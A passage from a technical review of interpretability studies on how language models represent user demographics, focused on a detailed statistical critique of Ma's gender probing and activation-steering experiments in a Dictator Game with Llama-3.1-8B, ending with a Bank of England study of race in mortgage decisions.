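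Real conversations contain far weaker clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations from two collections whose participants had reported their own demographics. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and kept each participant's conversations on one side of the train-test split so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a person's style. They scored the probes by macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses for each group and then averages over the groups, so that small groups count as much as large ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best probes scored about 40 when distinguishing all the groups and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 50. Scores were highest for English proficiency.

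Asking a model directly to guess participants' demographics worked little better. In one of the collections, Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, clearly beat the majority baseline for only two of seven attributes: gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9).

Even these modest scores may not reflect demographics as such. In one of the collections, women asked more often about cooking, travel and holidays, while men asked more often about machine learning, sport and music. A gender probe could therefore get part of its score by detecting the topic. Topic also affected the models' behaviour more than demographics did. After each conversation, the researchers asked the model for a salary recommendation. With Gemma, the recommendations for two users from the same demographic group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they had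 not. For users from different groups, these differences were only $3 to $14 larger.

The studies above labelled users by who they were or claimed to be. But a model may be wrong about its user, and only its own belief can affect its behaviour. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore took their labels from the model itself. After each of about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then averaged the probabilities of the model's answers. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income and whether the user meant well.

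Next, Holmov and colleagues compressed the hidden state $h$ at the end of each conversation into a user vector of only 128 numbers, $v = Ah$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. A second copy of the model received the question but not the conversation. Its only information about the user came from adding $Bv$ to its hidden state, where $B$ is another learned matrix. They trained both matrices until the second copy answered as much like the first as possible.

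On held-out conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, probes predicted the model's beliefs from the user vector with a macro F1 of 0.67, on a scale of 0 to 1. Probes on the full hidden state, which is 32 times larger, scored 0.70, and probes on random vectors scored 0.32, so the compression lost little. These scores are averages over all 13 attributes. They measure agreement with the model's own answers, not whether those answers were correct.

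For the study of personas, their most important result comes from comparing these probes with others trained on prompts in which the user openly states an attribute, such as not having much money. They tested all the probes on both kinds of text.

| Model | Trained on declarations, tested on declarations | Trained on declarations, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on declarations |
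|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Probes that were almost perfect on declarations did only slightly better than chance, about 0.34, on the beliefs the models formed in ordinary conversations. Part of the drop could come from a badly placed threshold, since some beliefs are very lopsided: Llama inferred that 94 per cent of users were university-educated. But Holmov and colleagues found that the declaration probes also fell from about 1.00 to 0.66 on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, where chance is 0.50. The direction that separates "I am a woman" from "I am a man" may therefore be a poor guide to what the model represents when it has only inferred that the user is a woman.

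### From decoding to use

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, measured both what a probe could find and what the model used in the same set of writing tasks. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "we" and "isn't it?", and one with fewer. They also told the model to sign off with a common male or female name.

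Probes on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished the two styles with 0.988 accuracy and identified the gender of the name with up to 0.717 accuracy, where chance is about 0.50. Requests in the style associated with women received simpler and less formal responses. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the gender of the name but does not use it to generate text.

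The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The probes read Llama, but the test with names appears to use GPT-4. That is their default for results on responses, and they name no other model for this test. One model may encode a name's gender even if that gender doesn't affect another model's responses. A simple word search could also score high on style, where the probe scored 0.988, because the rewriting inserted the telltale words. The name might also affect something they didn't measure.

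Researchers can test whether a reading is connected to the model's output by checking whether the two change together. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations that contained a demographic cue with matched neutral ones in five models. The strength of an internal signal tracked the change in the model's recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Because the cue might affect the signal and the recommendations by separate routes, they also removed the signal and found that this could suppress the cue's influence. When several cues appeared together, the internal signals largely added up but the changes in the recommendations did not, so the size of a reading doesn't directly predict the size of the effect on the output.

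Ma's prompts for an economic game state the assigned persona's gender, so a program that searches for the word "female" would classify every trial correctly. Floor and ceiling are therefore both 100 per cent, the headroom is zero, and a perfect gender probe would add nothing to what the prompt already states. The probe could also be perfect even if gender had no effect on the gifts.

Reading the hidden states in a game can still show where gender information goes. If the hidden state at the final position were the same for female and male personas, gender could not affect the amount, however clearly a probe could read it at the word "female". A probe that succeeds at the final position shows that gender information is present where it could affect the amount. Failure there is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the model could encode gender in a way that a linear probe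 misses.

A harder test would train the probe on personas labelled "male" and "female" and apply it to personas that have only a first name, or that the prompt describes in another language. The word search would do no better than chance on these personas, so a high probe score would show that the model represents something more general than the label. It is a separate question whether that representation influences the model's choice to give $10 or nothing. Ma approaches this question by comparing the gender vector with a vector for the decision itself.

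## Separating one variable from the others and relating it to the decision

To relate gender to the choice, Ma needs difference vectors for gender, the other variables in the prompt, and the choice itself. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and in some layer the gender vector, female minus male, is $g = (1, 2)$, the framing vector is $f = (2, 0)$ and the decision vector is $d = (3, 1)$. Framing is Ma's term for the version of the game, so $f$ is the average state for the give-only version minus the average for the version that also allows taking.

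### Subtracting what two variables share

The gender and framing vectors overlap, since both have a positive first number. Ma's concern is that a model may mix up its variables, for example if "female" and "younger" often occur together in its training text. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* therefore removes from each variable's vector whatever lies along the vectors of the others. What remains is the partial vector:

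$$g' = g - \frac{\langle g, f \rangle}{\lVert f \rVert^2}\, f.$$

The dot product $\langle g, f \rangle$ is $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0 = 2$, and the squared length of $f$ is 4, so the formula subtracts half of $f$, which is $(1, 0)$. This leaves $g' = (0, 2)$, which is at right angles to $f$. Removing gender from framing in the same way gives $f' = (2, 0) - \tfrac{2}{5}(1, 2) = (1.6, -0.8)$.

Ma has four variables, so each partial vector must be at right angles to the vectors for the other three. If those three overlap, the calculation has to remove everything in the original vector that lies in the space they span, because subtracting a separate component for each would not leave the result at right angles to all three. Ma refers to standard methods for this calculation.

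Ma's randomisation already separates the variables in the data, apart from chance imbalances, so any further overlap comes from the model. If the label "female" shifts the hidden state towards that of a younger persona, that shift is part of the label's effect, but the partial vector leaves it out. In the example, changing the label moves the state by $(1, 2)$, while the partial vector is $(0, 2)$. Ma calls the result the "pure" effect of a variable, which makes it sound like a regression coefficient with the other variables held constant, but a regression corrects for overlap in the data, not in the model.

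### Cosine, dot product and projection

The decision vector is the average hidden state in trials where the model gave $10 minus the average in trials where it gave nothing:

$$v_D^{(\ell)} = \bar{r}^{(\ell)}_{D=10} - \bar{r}^{(\ell)}_{D=0}.$$

Ma compares it with each variable's vector $v$ in three ways. Cosine similarity measures only the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

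$$\cos\theta = \frac{\langle v, d \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

The dot product also depends on their lengths:

$$\langle v, d \rangle = \lVert v \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert \cos\theta.$$

The projection is the part of $v$ that lies along $d$, and is itself a vector:

$$\text{Proj}_d(v) = \frac{\langle v, d \rangle}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d.$$

For the partial gender vector, the dot product is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 2$ and the squared length of $d$ is 10, so the projection is $0.2 \times (3, 1) = (0.6, 0.2)$. The table gives the results for both variables before and after the subtraction.

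| Vector | Value | Cosine with decision | Dot product with decision | Projection onto decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | (1, 2) | 0.71 | 5 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Partial gender | (0, 2) | 0.32 | 2 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Framing | (2, 0) | 0.95 | 6 | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Partial framing | (1.6, −0.8) | 0.71 | 4 | (1.2, 0.4) |

Ma interprets a positive dot product as a sign that the variable pushes the model towards giving, and the length of the projection as an effect size. On this reading, both a female persona and the give-only version encourage giving in the example, and framing has twice the effect of gender.

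Ma warns against relying on the cosine alone, citing research in which a learned space can stretch or shrink along some axes without changing the model's predictions. This changes the cosines, so Ma also reports dot products. But the dot product of two difference vectors is just as sensitive to stretching. If the first number of every hidden state were halved, framing's cosine with the decision would fall from 0.95 to 0.83, and its dot product from 6 to 1.5.

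### Every projection lies on the same line

Ma also uses the projection to steer the model, by adding it to the hidden states. Adding the whole partial vector could change the style of the answer or the reasons it gives, and Ma wanted to change only the amount. Ma describes the injected vectors for different variables as orthogonal (at right angles) and concludes that steering gender should not change the effects of the other variables.

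The formula rules this out because a projection onto $d$ is always $d$ multiplied by a number, so within a layer the projections of all four variables lie on one line. In the example, the projection for framing, $(1.2, 0.4)$, is twice the projection for gender, $(0.6, 0.2)$. Adding the gender projection with a coefficient of 2 is therefore the same intervention as adding the framing projection with a coefficient of 1, and nothing in it is specific to gender.

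Each partial vector is at right angles to the other variable's original vector, but the two partial vectors are not at right angles to each other, even before projection. The dot product of $(0, 2)$ and $(1.6, -0.8)$ is −1.6.

Projecting onto the decision vector also restores the framing that the earlier subtraction removed. The partial gender vector $(0, 2)$ contains no framing, but its projection $(0.6, 0.2)$ has a cosine of 0.95 with the framing vector, because it lies along the decision vector, which has that same cosine. The closer the decision vector is to the framing vector, the more injecting the projected "gender" vector resembles changing the rules of the game.

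### Ma's results layer by layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, the decision vector is very similar to the framing vector. Ma reports the cosines for each layer, and *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025), an earlier version of the article, plots the dot products on a scale that shows how far apart the variables are.

| Variable | Cosine with the decision vector | Partial dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Close to 1 | Reaches about 10 |
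| Gender | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Within about 0.01 of zero |
| Meeting the recipient | Low in early layers, then gradually higher | Within about 0.01 of zero |
| Age | High in the first two layers, then low and gradually falling | Within about 0.01 of zero |

The cosines vary more in layers 1 to 20 than in later layers. Ma suggests that the early layers are more sensitive to the variables in the prompt and that the later ones refine the representations. The dot products grow from layer to layer, which Ma interprets as the variables' influence accumulating before the model makes its decision.

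The dot products could grow across layers simply because hidden states usually get longer as each layer adds to the residual stream. If both difference vectors double in length, their dot product quadruples while the angle between them stays the same. The multiplier in the projection formula, $\langle v, d \rangle / \lVert d \rVert^2$, would allow a fairer comparison between layers because it expresses each variable's contribution as a share of the decision vector. In the example, it is 0.2 for partial gender, and it would still be 0.2 if every vector doubled in length.

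The result for age is also weaker than it looks. Ma concludes that age plays a significant role at the start of the decision and matters less later. Ma bases this on a high cosine in the first two layers, where the dot products are smallest. Two very short vectors can point in almost the same direction even if neither has a noticeable effect on the answer. If Ma built the age vector only from ages 20 and 40, with about 14 usable trials at each age, a chance imbalance in the prompts could easily mix a fifth of the framing vector into it.

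The difference in scale between framing and gender also matters for steering. In a layer where framing's partial dot product is 10 and gender's is 0.01, the gender projection is a thousand times shorter than the framing projection. Ma multiplied the gender projection by coefficients of up to 30, but even at 30 it would be only 3 per cent as long as the framing projection.

### Why gender aligns with the decision but contributes little

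Gender has a moderate cosine with the decision but a tiny dot product, which Ma calls a dissociation between alignment and magnitude. A short gender vector can produce this contrast. If the gender vector in the example were $(0.01, 0.02)$ instead of $(1, 2)$, its cosine with the decision would still be 0.71, but its dot product would drop from 5 to 0.05. A gender label may change the hidden state much less than a change in the rules does.

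But Ma compares moderate cosines for the original gender vector with tiny dot products for the partial one, so both the measure and the vector change. In the example, the subtraction alone lowers gender's cosine from 0.71 to 0.32 and its dot product from 5 to 2, even though the gender vector was never short.

When framing points almost exactly along the decision vector, a drop like this is unavoidable. The partial gender vector is at right angles to framing, so it must also be nearly at right angles to the decision. If framing's cosine with the decision is $c$, the cosine of any other variable's partial vector can be no larger than

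$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

With a framing cosine of 0.99, the cosines of the other variables can be at most 0.14 in magnitude once framing is subtracted. The partial dot products for gender, age and meeting are therefore small partly because framing was subtracted, regardless of how much those variables affect the choice.

Meeting the recipient multiplied the odds of a gift by 2.26 in the baseline trials, close to framing's 2.88. But the partial dot product for meeting is about a thousand times smaller than framing's, and on the same scale as those for gender and age, which had no detectable effect on giving. The partial dot product is therefore a poor guide to how much a variable changes the decision, so gender's low score is only weak evidence that gender doesn't matter.

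If the decision vector is almost parallel to the framing vector, gender's moderate cosine with the decision implies a similar cosine with framing. The model might represent gender and framing in similar directions, but the overlap could also be due to chance. In a sample of this size, chance would typically make the proportion of give-only prompts differ by three or four percentage points between female and male personas. A four-point gap adds 4 per cent of the framing vector to the measured gender vector. If the framing vector is 25 times as long as the true gender vector and at right angles to it, the added part is as long as the true gender vector, and the cosine between the measured gender and framing vectors rises from zero to about 0.7.

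If the gender and framing directions overlap by chance, subtracting framing is the right correction, but if they overlap because the model represents gender and framing similarly, the subtraction also removes part of gender's effect. Ma reports how many usable trials had each gender and how many had each version of the game, but not how many had each combination. Those counts would help to decide between the two explanations.

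### What the decision vector contains

The way the decision vector is constructed creates a further problem, which Ma doesn't discuss. Ma could randomise the four variables in the prompt, but not the model's choice. Variable values that encourage giving are therefore more common in trials that ended in a $10 gift than in trials that ended in nothing.

The published counts and odds ratios allow an estimate of these differences:

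| Prompt feature | Share of trials giving $10 | Share of trials giving nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator can only give | 67% | 42% | 25 points |
| Dictator will meet the recipient | 49% | 30% | 19 points |
| Female persona | 49% | 44% | 5 points |

Subtracting one average from the other therefore mixes about a quarter of the framing vector and about a fifth of the meeting vector into the decision vector. This would happen even if the hidden states contained no separate representation of the choice.

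How much else the decision vector contains depends on where in the text Ma recorded the hidden states. Suppose it was at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Two trials with the same prompt then have identical states even if one ends with $10 and the other with nothing, because the random choice of tokens comes afterwards. If $h(p)$ is the state for prompt $p$, and $q_{10}(p)$ and $q_0(p)$ are that prompt's shares of the $10 trials and the $0 trials, then

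$$v_D = \sum_p \bigl[q_{10}(p) - q_0(p)\bigr]\, h(p).$$

The choice enters this formula only through the shares, so the vector reflects nothing except which prompts led to which choice. With just two prompts, one for each version of the game, the estimated shares would give

$$v_D = (0.67 - 0.42)\,h(\text{give}) + (0.33 - 0.58)\,h(\text{take}) = 0.25\,\bigl[h(\text{give}) - h(\text{take})\bigr].$$

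The decision vector would be a quarter of the framing vector, and the cosine between them would be 1. With all four variables, the cosine falls below 1 but can stay close to it. If the variables' effects on the hidden state add up, the decision vector is roughly $0.25$ times framing plus $0.19$ times meeting plus $0.05$ times gender, with a small contribution from age. Suppose the framing vector is three times as long as the meeting and gender vectors, all three are at right angles to one another, and age adds almost nothing. The cosine between the framing and decision vectors is then 0.97. A long framing vector is plausible because framing changes what the dictator is allowed to do, while gender changes only one label.

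So a cosine near 1 would be expected even if the model had no direction dedicated to generosity. Framing does affect the gifts, as the behavioural results show. But the two versions of the game also produce differences in the hidden states that have no bearing on the amount given, such as whether the prompt mentions taking money. The decision vector includes those differences in the same proportion as the ones that affect the amount.

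If Ma instead recorded the states while the model was writing its answer, they could differ between trials with the same prompt. Just before the amount, the state could reflect an explanation that the model had already begun and that made one amount more likely. After the amount, it could simply reflect the "10" or "0" just written, much as a probe at the word "female" can recognise the word. In both cases the decision vector could contain information about the choice, but the imbalance in framing would remain. Neither version of the article gives the token position, but the script Ma released for recording the baseline states should show it.

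A better way to compute the decision vector would be to compare the model's states in $10 and $0 trials that have the same prompt, then average the differences over many prompts. Trials with the same prompt have identical states at the end of it, so the states would have to come from a later token, ideally the last one before the amount. This method would also need more data, since 571 usable trials spread over 328 possible combinations leave fewer than two per prompt on average. Researchers could avoid comparing trials by subtracting the output layer's weights for "0" from its weights for "10". The resulting direction affects the relative probability of the two amounts by construction, at least after the last layer.

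If the states come from the end of the prompt, the cosine between the gender vector and Ma's decision vector mainly measures how much the gender vector resembles the framing vector. It provides little evidence about whether playing a woman makes the model more inclined to give.

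## Injecting the gender component in the Dictator Game

Steering tests more directly whether gender affects the choice, because it changes the hidden states while the model plays. In the last part of *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma added the projected gender vector to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and checked whether the gap in giving between female and male personas changed.

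### The formula and the grid

At layer $\ell$, Ma replaces the hidden state $r^{(\ell)}$ with

$$\tilde{r}^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell)} + \alpha \, \text{Proj}_d(g'),$$

where $g'$ is the partial gender vector, $d$ is the decision vector at the same layer and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Ma describes a positive coefficient as amplifying the model's representation of gender and a negative one as reducing it.

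Ma predicts the effect with a linear approximation. If $f$ converts the last hidden state into an amount $D$, and $p$ is the injected projection, then

$$f(r + \alpha p) \approx D + \alpha \, \langle \nabla f(r), p \rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(r)$ measures how quickly the amount changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. According to this formula, doubling the coefficient doubles the change in the amount, and reversing its sign reverses the change. Ma expects an injection at an early layer to have a larger effect, because more layers build on it, and an injection at a late layer to have a more localised effect.

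Ma injected the gender component at every layer except the last, where it would have acted almost directly on the output. At each of these 31 layers, Ma used 61 coefficients, from −30 to 30. Ma notes, citing Turner and colleagues, that coefficients beyond about ±15 can make a model produce nonsense, but doubled that limit to explore a wider range.

Ma ran 1,000 trials in each of the 31 × 61 = 1,891 settings, or almost 1.9 million in total. For each setting, Ma then repeated the baseline regression on the trials that passed the arithmetic check. The main result is the female coefficient, the difference between female and male personas in the log-odds of giving $10. It was 0.211 in the baseline and not significant.

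### Ma's results and interpretation

The female coefficient was significantly different from zero in 320 settings (16.92 per cent). It was positive in 315 of these, ranging from 0.32 to 0.66, and negative in the other five. Many of the positive results came from settings with a negative steering coefficient, which Ma had expected to have the opposite effect. Across the grid, the correlation between the steering coefficient and the female coefficient was between -0.05 and 0.05.

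Ma concludes that a substantial proportion of the injections influenced the model's decisions, and that a researcher can pick a setting that produces the desired gender effect because the significant coefficients cover a continuous range. Ma also says that the results show no clear pattern and that their correlation with the steering coefficient is much weaker than expected in theory. Ma suggests that the model's representations interact in complex ways that the method doesn't fully capture, and cautions that the size and sign of such effects, and the layers where they occur, may differ between models.

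Ma also checked for side effects on the other three variables. In 284 of the 320 settings, only the female coefficient counted as changed, and Ma calls these manipulations robust. Most of the exceptions involved whether the dictator would meet the recipient.

Palmer and colleagues and Sun and Zhang both found that adding vectors shifted models' choices systematically, so the missing trend is not a general problem with steering in economic games. Ma's published figures suggest some explanations simpler than complex interactions, although the calculations below are not Ma's.

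### The same push for every persona

In any one setting, Ma added the same vector to every trial, whether the persona was male or female. Let $L(r)$ be the log-odds of a $10 gift when the hidden state is $r$, and let $r_F$ and $r_M$ be the states for a female and a male persona in otherwise identical prompts. By Ma's own linear approximation, the gender gap after the injection is

$$L(r_F) - L(r_M) + \alpha \, \langle \nabla L(r_F) - \nabla L(r_M), \; p \rangle.$$

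The first two terms are the gap before the injection. The last term is zero if the model is equally sensitive to the injection in both cases. The injection then makes giving either more common or less common for everyone, which changes the constant in the regression but not the female coefficient.

For example, suppose that male personas give in 65 per cent of trials and female personas in 70 per cent, a difference of about 0.23 in log-odds. An injection that adds 1 to everyone's log-odds raises the rates to about 83 and 86 per cent. The gap in percentage points shrinks because both rates are closer to 100, but the difference in log-odds is still 0.23.

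The correlation that Ma expected therefore doesn't follow from the formula, which predicts a trend in how often the model gives but no trend in the gap between female and male personas. A correlation of 0.05 would mean that moving the steering coefficient from −30 to 30 changed the female coefficient by only about 0.03 on average.

The gender gap in giving could still change if the model were more sensitive to the injection under one gender label than the other. But that would be secondary to the injection's effect on giving overall, so I would first check the share of $10 gifts at each steering coefficient. Ma reports the female coefficient and how the other variables' coefficients changed, but not this share.

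To amplify the influence of gender, the injection would have to differ between the two groups, for example by adding the vector in trials with female personas and subtracting it in trials with male ones. Even this would be uninformative with Ma's projection, because it lies along the decision vector. The injection would push female personas towards giving and male personas away from it, so the gap would widen whether or not the model represents gender.

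### The size of the push

The injected vector was also very short. In the late layers, even with a coefficient of 30, it was only about 3 per cent as long as framing's projection.

In the baseline, the give-only version of the game raised the log-odds of a gift by 1.059. If the strongest injection, at 3 per cent of the projection, has 3 per cent of that effect, it adds about 0.03 to the log-odds, which raises the chance of a gift from 65 to 65.7 per cent. A typical setting had about 615 usable trials, so chance alone moves the observed share of gifts by about two percentage points in either direction, and no single setting could reveal such a small effect.

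Pooling the settings in Ma's existing data might be enough to show whether the injection had any effect on giving. Across the 31 layers, there are about 19,000 usable trials with a coefficient of 30 and about 19,000 with −30. If the ratio between gender and framing were similar in every layer, giving would differ by about 1.4 percentage points between these two groups, or about three standard errors.

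The coefficient of 30 is not comparable to the recommended limit of 15, because the size of an injection also depends on the vector being multiplied. Thirty times a tiny vector can still be tiny, and Turner and colleagues multiplied much larger vectors, such as the difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate".

The arithmetic check provides independent evidence that the injections were weak. An intervention strong enough to disrupt the model should make it fail the check more often. Ma reports that between 571 and 659 trials passed in each setting, with a mean of 615.47 and a standard deviation of 15.33. If every trial in every setting had the same 61.5 per cent chance of passing, the standard deviation would be

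$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.615 \times 0.385} \approx 15.4.$$

Chance therefore accounts for all of the variation. The model did the arithmetic about equally well at every layer and with every coefficient.

### How a constant effect could produce 320 significant results

If the injections did so little, the 320 significant results need another explanation. They can't all be false positives, because if gender had no effect in any setting, only about 95 of the 1,891 tests (5 per cent) would be significant by chance, and about half of those would be negative.

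Ma tests whether the female coefficient differs from zero, but not whether it differs from its value without steering. If the model always gives slightly more when it plays a woman, some runs will reach significance and others won't, even if steering does nothing.

The baseline's 95 per cent interval runs from −0.153 to 0.575, which implies a standard error of

$$\frac{0.575 + 0.153}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.186.$$

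The steered runs had more usable trials, which reduces the standard error to about $0.186 \times \sqrt{571/615} \approx 0.179$. A coefficient is then significant if its absolute value exceeds $1.96 \times 0.179 \approx 0.351$.

If the true coefficient is 0.18 in every setting, an estimate exceeds 0.351 when chance adds at least 0.171 (0.95 standard errors), which happens in about 17 per cent of runs. It falls below −0.351 only when chance subtracts at least 0.531 (almost three standard errors), which happens in about 0.15 per cent. The table compares Ma's results with those expected from a grid of this size under this assumption.

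| Result | Reported | Expected if the injections change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Significant female coefficients | 320 (16.9%) | 325 (17.2%) |
| Positive and significant | 315 | 322 |
| Negative and significant | 5 | 3 |
| Lowest and highest female coefficient | −0.525 and 0.665 | About −0.43 and 0.79 |
| Correlation with the steering coefficient | Smaller than 0.05 | Smaller than 0.05 in 97% of such grids |
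| Standard deviation of usable trials | 15.33 | 15.4 |

The first row matches partly because 0.18 was chosen to reproduce it. With the baseline estimate of 0.211, about 22 per cent of the results would be significant. However, 0.18 is well within the baseline's interval, and the other rows were not fitted.

The extremes match least well, as both are about 0.1 lower than expected. A few settings may really have lowered the female coefficient, and rerunning the most negative ones would show whether they did. The counts also don't rule out small differences between settings, because a true coefficient that varied around 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.05 would produce about the same number of significant results.

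Ma's results for gender would be very different under the stricter test used for the other variables. In the appendix, Ma counts the coefficient of age, framing or meeting as changed only if its 95 per cent interval doesn't overlap with the baseline's. To pass this test on the positive side, the female coefficient would need an estimate above about 0.93, which would put its whole interval above 0.575. The highest estimate in the grid is 0.665, so none of the 315 positive results would count as a change. On the negative side, the estimate would have to be below about −0.50, and the lowest estimate is just below that.

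This matters for Ma's suggestion that researchers can choose a setting to get the gender effect they want. Suppose someone picks the setting with a coefficient of 0.66 because a simulation needs a large gender difference. If the true value is 0.18 everywhere, that setting's estimate was the highest of 1,891 only by chance, and a new run will produce 0.18 on average. Ma's guidelines recommend comparing steered results with human data and choosing the closest match. That match could also be due to chance, unless new trials confirm it. The guidelines also recommend setting the interventions and the criteria for success in advance, which would help prevent this mistake.

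If the injections did nothing, the grid is still useful as a repetition of the baseline with about 1.16 million usable trials instead of 571. A female coefficient of about 0.18 would raise the chance of a gift from 65 to 69 per cent, and so many trials would leave little doubt that the difference is real. This would fit the small positive effect that Ma found for the same model in the earlier behavioural study, but it would apply only to this wording of the game.

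### Why the baseline looks unusual

In the grid, the coefficient on whether the dictator would meet the recipient changed most often. The appendix marks it as changed in about 240 of the 1,891 settings (13 per cent), compared with two for age and none for framing. Ma suggests that gender and meeting interact in the model, and notes a similar result in studies of people, where women's generosity changes more than men's as social distance increases.

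Changes in the meeting coefficient are no more common where the female coefficient is significant, although an interaction of this kind should make them so. Another variable changed in 36 of the 320 settings with a significant female coefficient (11 per cent), slightly below the rate for the whole grid. Picking 320 settings at random would therefore give about as many robust manipulations as the 284 Ma reports.

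The meeting coefficient may seem to change because of the baseline. It was 0.815 in the baseline, but the colour scale of Ma's heat map implies that it ranged from about −0.25 to 0.82 in the steered runs. Nearly every setting, with either sign of the steering coefficient, therefore produced a lower value than the baseline. If the true coefficient in the steered runs were always 0.29, chance would make the estimate low enough to count as changed in about 12 per cent of settings, close to the 13 per cent Ma found.

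The baseline is unusual in two other ways. Only 571 of its trials passed the arithmetic check, which ties the lowest count in the grid and is 2.9 standard deviations below the average. Its pseudo-$R^2$, a rough measure of how well the four variables together predict the gifts, was 0.077, compared with an average of 0.050 in the steered runs.

Ma argues that the injected vector nudges the model towards a clearer decision, which helps it follow the format and get the sums right. Ma also attributes the lower pseudo-$R^2$ to the injection, because it influences the decision but isn't one of the four variables in the regression. An earlier draft instead described the lower pseudo-$R^2$ as a possible sign that the injections had disrupted the original relationships between the variables and the decision.

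The nudge is an unlikely explanation for the higher pass rate. Nudges towards giving and away from it should have different effects, and stronger nudges should have larger ones, but the pass counts vary too little for such differences. The nudge doesn't explain the lower pseudo-$R^2$ well either. Every trial within a setting receives the same nudge, so it can't explain why the model gives in one trial and not in another. The weaker effect of meeting is a simpler explanation, since a drop in its coefficient from 0.815 to 0.29 would by itself lower the pseudo-$R^2$ to roughly 0.05.

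The baseline run may be unusual by chance, but results almost three standard deviations from the average are rare, and the baseline has two of about that size, the pass count and the meeting coefficient. Ma produced the baseline and the steered runs with separate scripts, so something other than the injected vector may have differed between them. Either way, meeting the recipient probably matters less than the baseline suggests. A coefficient of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a gift by about 1.3, rather than by 2.26.

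### Testing whether the injection works

The grid already contains a better comparison than the baseline. One of the 61 steering coefficients is zero, and adding zero times a vector leaves the hidden state unchanged. If Ma ran the 31 settings that use it like the others, they contain about 19,000 usable trials without any injection, from the same script as the steered ones. If their average female coefficient is close to 0.18 and their average pass count is close to 615, the injection explains neither the significant results nor the difference from the baseline. In that case, about five of the 31 should also have a significant female coefficient. Readers can check this count without the raw data, because a histogram along the edge of Ma's heat map of the female coefficients shows the number of significant results for each steering coefficient.

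The next step would be to replace the 1,891 separate regressions with one that uses all the trials:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{gift})}{1 - P(\text{gift})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 \alpha + \beta_3 \alpha F + \text{other variables},$$

where $F$ is 1 for a female persona and 0 for a male one. Here $\beta_2$ measures whether steering changes giving among male personas, and $\beta_3$ measures whether it changes the gap between female and male personas. With this many trials, the standard error for the change in the gap between coefficients of −30 and 30 would be about 0.014. The effects could cancel out if the gender vector points towards giving in some layers and away from it in others. Fitting the regression separately for each layer would avoid this, at the cost of a standard error of about 0.08.

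These analyses can show whether Ma's injection had any effect, but not whether the model uses its representation of gender. The partial gender vector is almost at right angles to the decision vector, so the projection discards nearly all of it. To test whether the model uses the representation, researchers would have to inject the whole partial vector, as they have done with race in other decisions.

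Ma should also test the original gender vector, before anything is subtracted from it, because its effect can be predicted concretely. The vector is the female average minus the male one. If it works, adding it once to male personas' hidden states, at the position where Ma measured it, should make them give about as often as unsteered female personas, and subtracting it from female personas should make them give about as often as unsteered male ones. Unlike Ma's grid, this design steers the two groups differently, so it can change the gap between them.

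Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a set of random vectors of the same length, injected at the same layer. If these change giving as much as the gender vector does, the effect comes from disturbing the model's activations rather than from gender. The second is the framing vector, which should make the model give more often in the version of the game that allows taking. If it has no effect, the problem is probably in the method or the code, and a null result for gender would be weak evidence that gender doesn't matter.

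The gender effect is small, so each condition needs far more than 1,000 trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in the female coefficient, about the size of the whole baseline effect, researchers would need roughly 12,500 trials in each of the two conditions they compare. The 1.89 million trials in Ma's grid would have been enough for about 150 such conditions.

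## Injecting or removing a demographic signal in other decisions

Ma's injection contained almost nothing of the gender vector, so it couldn't show what the whole vector does. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, tested a whole vector for race in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They had Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, decide on mortgage applications, and then added the full difference between the average hidden states for Black and White applicants. Race here is that of an applicant described in the prompt, not of a persona the model plays.

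### Equal approvals, different hidden states

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of loan applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the applicant's name. One name came from a list of 15 associated with Black Americans, and the other from a list of 15 associated with White Americans. The software blocked every token except A (approve) and B (deny). The decision margin is the model's score for A minus its score for B, and a positive margin means approval.

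The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. In 12 pairs it approved only the White-name application, and in 10 only the Black-name one. These counts give a 95 per cent interval for the gap of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so any average effect of the names is very small. The estimate is much more precise than Ma's baseline for gender, partly because the two applications in each pair differ only in the name.

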